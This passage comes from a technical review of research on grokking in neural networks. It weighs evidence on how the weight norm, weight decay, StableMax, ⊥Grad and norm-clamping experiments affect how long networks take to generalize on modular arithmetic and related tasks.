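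They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened sooner in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any improvement, and test accuracy stayed at chance. As a check, they removed the gradient for the correct answers in a network that was starting to generalize, and it stopped improving in much the same way.

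They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this replacement, called *StableMax*, the network trained on 40% of the pairs and grokked without weight decay, while its norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, even in a deeper network trained with a form of cross-entropy.

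The result is weaker evidence about timing, because StableMax changes the effect of a large norm. Suppose the correct one of 113 answers scores 100 and all the others score 0. The ordinary softmax gives the correct answer a probability indistinguishable from 1, while StableMax gives it 101/213, or 47%, which leaves plenty of loss to reduce. StableMax is equivalent to applying the softmax to scores compressed by a logarithm, so the norm can grow a lot without making the network extremely confident.

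Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute weights, which favors sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. Another was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favors low-rank matrices. Both penalties produced grokking on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs used for training. Under the sparsity penalty, the network generalized even though the ordinary weight norm rose.

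A model can come to generalize while its weight norm rises. Suppose the right answer is always x₁, and a linear model a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ is trained on one example with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and answer 2. Any weights with 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 fit it. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches (0.8, 0.4), which is wrong for most other inputs and has a norm of 0.89. A weak sparsity penalty then slowly moves the weights along the line of solutions toward (1, 0), which is right for every input and has a norm of 1.

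Notsawo and colleagues also proved, for a broad class of penalties, that a penalty of strength β needs a further time of order 1/(ηβ) to take effect after the network has fitted the data. The proof assumes that the training loss is steep enough near the starting point, and the late change improves generalization only if the penalty favors a solution that generalizes. We should therefore expect a delay inversely proportional to the penalty's strength from almost any weak penalty, so finding one with weight decay isn't evidence that the ordinary weight norm is special.

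Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, similarly concluded from less artificial data that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, networks trained on MNIST digits and IMDb reviews grokked outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was rising. These results show that grokking does not require the norm to fall or to be in that range, but they leave open whether the same networks would have generalized sooner at a smaller norm.

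### Equal norms and unequal delays

How soon a network generalizes evidently depends on which weights it has as well as on their norm. In *Grokking Tickets*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) compared a sparse subnetwork with a dense network of the same norm, and the sparse one generalized faster. If the norm alone decided the timing, both should have generalized at the same time. Sparse subnetworks like this one normally come from pruning a trained network, so the choice of weights may already contain information about the solution.

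Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found the same mismatch without pruning. They compared networks that used ReLU hidden units with networks that used GELU, a smoother alternative. Both grokked at the same norm, but one had a delay 6.9 times as long as the other. Each configuration was run only once.

A model can also reach a small norm without generalizing. In the linear example above, weight decay would hold the weights near (0.8, 0.4), because that is the smallest solution that fits. Notsawo and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to recover sparse targets with shallow linear models. Weight decay caused an abrupt late change in the test error, but the model did not generalize, whatever the scale of its initial weights.

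### Holding the norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues varied the norm directly. They measured w_c in small networks trained freely on modular addition, then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and data. Once the networks had memorized the training pairs, the researchers rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at ρw_c. *Omnigrok*'s constrained transformer used similar rescaling, but Truong and colleagues could compare the delays at several norms.

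The main experiment used p = 59, 40% of the pairs and a weight decay of γ = 1. These are the median numbers of steps before generalization, from 16 random seeds:

| ρ | Norm held at | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at all four norms, so none of these norms is a strict requirement. The time grew approximately as

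T ∝ e^(kρ), with k ≈ 7.5

Raising the held norm by a tenth of w_c therefore roughly doubles the time.

In the paper, raising the norm from ρ = 0.85 to ρ = 1.30 lengthened the delay about 19-fold, while the exponential formula predicts 29-fold. The formula is more accurate between 0.85 and 1.15, where it predicts a factor of 9.5 and the measured factor was 9.0. In a finer set of ten norms, the delay followed the exponential up to ρ = 1.25. At 1.30 it was about 30% shorter than predicted, even in longer runs that gave every network time to generalize.

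The researchers repeated the experiment at five moduli. At p = 31, networks held at 0.85w_c memorized but did not generalize in the time allowed, perhaps because the norm was too small for the task. The other four gave k = 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1 for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. Truong and colleagues consider the decline within the noise and fit all four with k ≈ 7.5. A constant k is hard to distinguish from a slowly falling one over such a small range of moduli. It is also unclear whether the norm matters only relative to w_c, since a fit using the absolute norm was nearly as good (R² of 0.988 versus 0.996).

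Holding networks at exactly w_c directly tests whether reaching that norm is enough. These networks did not generalize until about step 4,077, about as late as networks trained freely. Networks held at 0.85w_c had typically generalized by step 1,492, so the researchers must have started rescaling before then. The networks held at w_c therefore spent more than 2,500 steps at that norm before generalizing. If the delay were simply the time that decay takes to bring the norm down to w_c, setting it to w_c at once should have removed most of the delay.

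The experiment also separates the norm from weight decay. Decay multiplies every weight matrix by 1 − ηγ, but the rescaling that holds the norm fixed immediately undoes this. Decay therefore has almost no effect, and the training loss must be driving the network toward a solution that generalizes. The norm affects how quickly that happens, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it merely accompanies generalization, at least in these networks.

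For norms below w_c, the speedup was indistinguishable from the effect of stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues say no weight decay setting reaches the high norms that produce long delays, but they compared only γ of 1 or more. Their freely trained networks with γ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamped norm at ρ = 1.15. The high-norm states may therefore be less unusual than the paper suggests.

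### The effective learning rate

A larger norm could slow training because an update of a given size changes large weights proportionally less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that this *effective learning rate*, the size of the updates relative to the weights, drives the transition. Truong and colleagues report that Lyle's team sped up feature learning by raising this rate.

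Faster updates helped in the clamped runs, where raising η shortened the delay at every norm. But the effective learning rate does not seem to be the whole explanation. Under Adam, the size of an update is roughly proportional to η, so a network held at 1.15w_c with η = 0.002 has an effective learning rate about 1.5 times that of a network held at 0.85w_c with η = 0.001. If only this rate mattered, the first network should generalize sooner, but it took 12,317 steps, compared with 1,492 for the second.

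An eightfold increase in the learning rate η shortened the delay 1.7-fold at the two highest norms and 3.2-fold at w_c, so the paper's summary of the effect as about twofold understates it. In free training, the learning rate also controls how quickly weight decay shrinks the norm, an effect that the clamp removes.

### Changing the norm once

Changing the norm once had little effect on the delay. When the researchers rescaled the weights once, to a norm between 0.70 and 1.30 times w_c, and then trained normally, the median delay stayed within about 15% of its usual value. Rescaling one group of weights by a factor of 0.8 changed it by about 3%. Lowering the initial norm and then training freely did not speed up generalization, because the norm returned to its usual path. This suggests that *Omnigrok*'s constrained transformer lost its delay because its norm stayed low rather than because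 it started low.

A simple calculation suggests that the weak effect of a single change in the norm doesn't count against the weight-norm explanation. With ηγ = 0.001, decay alone removes a 30% excess in the norm in ln(1.3)/0.001 ≈ 260 steps. Even if the network made no progress during that time, the delay would grow by only about 6% of 4,077 steps, so the norm has to stay high for a long time to have a large effect.

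Rupa (2026) found something similar in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, a study of image classifiers that Truong and colleagues discuss. Rupa multiplied the size of the features feeding the last layer by 0.3 or 3, then let training continue. The features returned to their usual size and took about as long as before to reach their final arrangement. Rupa concluded that the usual size is where training tends to settle, not what causes the features to reach that arrangement. But a single rescaling can't show which explanation is right if training quickly reverses it.

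### Removing the push toward larger weights

The clamp experiments come from one group, but an intervention by Prieto and colleagues independently supports an effect on timing. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the updates increasingly pointed in the direction of this scaling. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment.

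They therefore removed the part of the gradient that lies along the weights:

g⊥ = g − (W · g / W · W) W

Here g is the gradient and W is the list of all the weights. The researchers call the method *⊥Grad*. Without weight decay, ordinary gradient descent did not generalize on subtraction modulo 113. With ⊥Grad, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad combined with AdamW also generalized sooner than the best weight decay setting they tried.

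Under plain gradient descent, ⊥Grad keeps the weight norm almost constant. It removes the part of each update that would only scale the weights up or down. The remaining part is perpendicular to the weights, so an update as large as 1% of the norm increases the norm by just 0.005%. The comparison therefore suggests that growth in the norm can delay generalization, or prevent it within the length of a run. The AdamW version is a less clean test because Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can make the norm change again.

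Prieto and colleagues interpret weight decay in the same way. At first, increasing the scores lowers the training loss by more than the larger weights add to the penalty, so the network keeps scaling up. Later the two effects balance, and only changes in other directions still lower the total loss. On this view, decay allows generalization mainly by keeping the scores in a range where the training loss still provides a useful gradient.

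### When the total norm loses its meaning

The norm can control timing in this way only if it controls the size of the scores. Many transformers use *LayerNorm*, which rescales each internal vector to a standard size. Doubling the weights before a LayerNorm barely changes the vector that leaves it, so the total weight norm can change with almost no effect on the output.

Truong and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the final layer, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3 to 5%. But no single norm controlled the timing, since holding the final layer's norm high delayed grokking at most twofold, and doing the same for an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

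Without LayerNorm, the effect was larger than in the simpler networks. Holding the norm at 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times w_c gave median times of 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps. This 35% increase in the norm multiplied the time by 103, which corresponds to k ≈ 15. At ρ = 1.20, the growth had begun to slow. The exponential form also fit this transformer, but with a different k, so predicting the time for a new architecture would require new measurements.

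Yıldırım (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, took the opposite approach and normalized a transformer so that its internal vectors and scores could not grow arbitrarily large. According to Truong and colleagues' paper on the delay law, this network learned addition modulo 113 without weight decay and without a separate period of memorization. The same constraints did not speed up learning on permutations of five objects. Limiting the size of these quantities evidently does not prevent the delay on every task, and it may have helped on addition partly because the constraint suits circular representations.

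Clamping the norm also gave different results on sparse parity, where the network has to find the few bits that determine the answer. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay, and the norm at grokking depended on the amount of data. But in the delay-law experiments, all 15 parity networks generalized without delay, and their squared norm rose by 64 to 97% after they fitted the training data. Whether parity produces grokking therefore depends on the setup.

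### A logarithmic law and an exponential one

The same group's *Norm-Separation Delay Law* makes the delay proportional to the logarithm of a norm ratio, whereas the relationship in the clamp experiments is exponential. Both results can hold because weight decay reduces the time the network spends at high norms in free training, while the clamp keeps it there.

One way to combine them, which neither paper derives, is to suppose that a network completes a share 1/T(ρ) of the necessary progress at each step, where T(ρ) is the time it would need if held at its current norm. A network that starts well above w_c makes little progress until decay has brought it down, which takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps. It then does most of the work near w_c:

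total time ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) + time needed near w_c

The first term is *Omnigrok*'s formula, which omits the second. The second term can be thousands of steps long, as the clamped networks at ρ = 1 show.

The data for the logarithmic law also suggest that it is incomplete. Truong and colleagues trained transformers on addition with seven moduli from 53 to 127. The ratio of the squared norm at memorization to the squared norm after grokking fell from 28.5 to 7.5 as the modulus grew. Their formula predicts that the delay should fall from 1,679 steps to 1,004. It actually fell from 2,086 to 585, so the formula gets the direction right but predicts only about half the drop.

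The formula fits multiplication less well. At p = 97, it gives delays of about 1,320 steps for addition and 2,050 for multiplication, a ratio of 1.6. The measured delays were 950 and 3,320, a ratio of 3.5. The paper attributes multiplication's longer delay to its larger norm ratio, but the norm ratio accounts for less than half of the difference. Multiplication may take longer to learn at any given norm.

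Truong and colleagues also offer a proof that the norm must be higher at memorization than after grokking. The proof assumes that a network already at the lower norm either generalizes at once or has no delay caused by the norm. The networks clamped at w_c show that this assumption is too strong. In the delay-law experiments, three of ten networks with γ = 2 generalized after about 44,000 steps on average, although the average squared norm was nearly the same at memorization (599) and afterward (602). These three networks may also have memorized late, so they are a less certain counterexample.

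### Disturbing the representation at a matched norm

A third experiment by the group seems to contradict the clamp. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how widely a transformer spreads its internal representations across the available dimensions. Let q_k be the share of the total variation that lies along the kth principal direction of a d-dimensional representation. The *spectral entropy* is

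H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k / ln d

H equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all d dimensions and 0 when it lies in a single one. On addition modulo 97, with 20% of the pairs for training, H started near 0.78 and had fallen to about 0.61 when the networks generalized. For d = 128, these values correspond to an even spread over about 44 and 19 dimensions.

To slow this concentration, Truong and colleagues blended each example's representation with 10% of another example's at every training step. This raised the average time to generalize from 14,360 steps to 19,420. They then repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights so that their norm tracked that of the undisturbed runs. Twenty-eight of 30 networks generalized, after 22,664 steps on average. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of the delay.

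The result shows that the norm's path over time does not determine the delay by itself. It doesn't rule out an effect of the norm, because the researchers matched the norm instead of varying it. The matched runs took about 3,200 steps longer than runs with blending alone, so the change in norm may have mattered. Blending also makes every training example noisier, which could delay generalization regardless of the entropy. The researchers acknowledge that such side effects could confound the result.

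The group's experiments also gave conflicting results on how the norm normally changes during training. In the entropy study, it rose and then leveled off before the networks generalized. In the delay-law study, it fell steeply, although the transformer, modulus, learning rate and weight decay were the same. The main difference was the amount of training data, 20% of the pairs instead of 50%. The entropy study also reports that a simple network without attention failed to grok at p = 41 in 80,000 steps, and suggests that such networks lack the right structure. But the clamped networks at p = 41 had no attention either, and they all grokked.

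The evidence for an exponential delay is therefore detailed, but it comes from one research group and covers only two small architectures and modular addition with small primes. Independent evidence from ⊥Grad shows that preventing the norm from growing helps, but not how the delay depends on the norm.

### Whether the U curve reflects stopping too early

*Omnigrok* reports a U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm on modular addition, based on networks that Liu and colleagues trained at a series of fixed norms. The clamp results raise the possibility that networks held at high norms generalize late instead of never. If so, some of the high test loss at large norms may be there because training stopped too soon.

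In an earlier report, Truong and colleagues mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because none of their networks held at 1.30w_c had generalized by step 20,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. When they trained for longer, the networks generalized. Similarly, the transformer without LayerNorm held at 1.15w_c had not generalized after 30,000 steps but did so at about 74,000.

*Omnigrok*'s curve extends to norms far above these. If the exponential with k = 7.5 continued to twice w_c, the time would be about 1,800 times as long as at w_c, or more than seven million steps at p = 59. This is probably an overestimate, since the growth slows above about 1.25w_c. Still, almost any practical limit on training time would produce a right arm, and a longer limit should move it to higher norms. On this reading, w_c would mark the norms at which training finds a general solution within the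 limit, and its upper edge would depend partly on how long the experimenter trains.

This is an inference, and it may explain only part of the arm. The clamp experiments tested no norm above 1.30w_c, and Truong and colleagues leave open whether grokking becomes impossible at some higher norm. Softmax collapse is a reason to expect that it does in practice. When Prieto and colleagues repeated *Omnigrok*'s cross-entropy experiment on MNIST, with initial weights 100 times the standard size, collapse soon affected almost all the training examples. Learning stopped without weight decay, but with weight decay the norm fell, the collapse eased and test accuracy rose again.

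The same thing could happen to a network held at a very large norm, and then more training would not help. If the right arm comes from stopping early, longer runs should lower it. If it comes from rounding, higher numerical precision should lower it but longer runs should not. If the arm remained after both changes, that would be much stronger evidence that training at large norms leads to solutions that never generalize.
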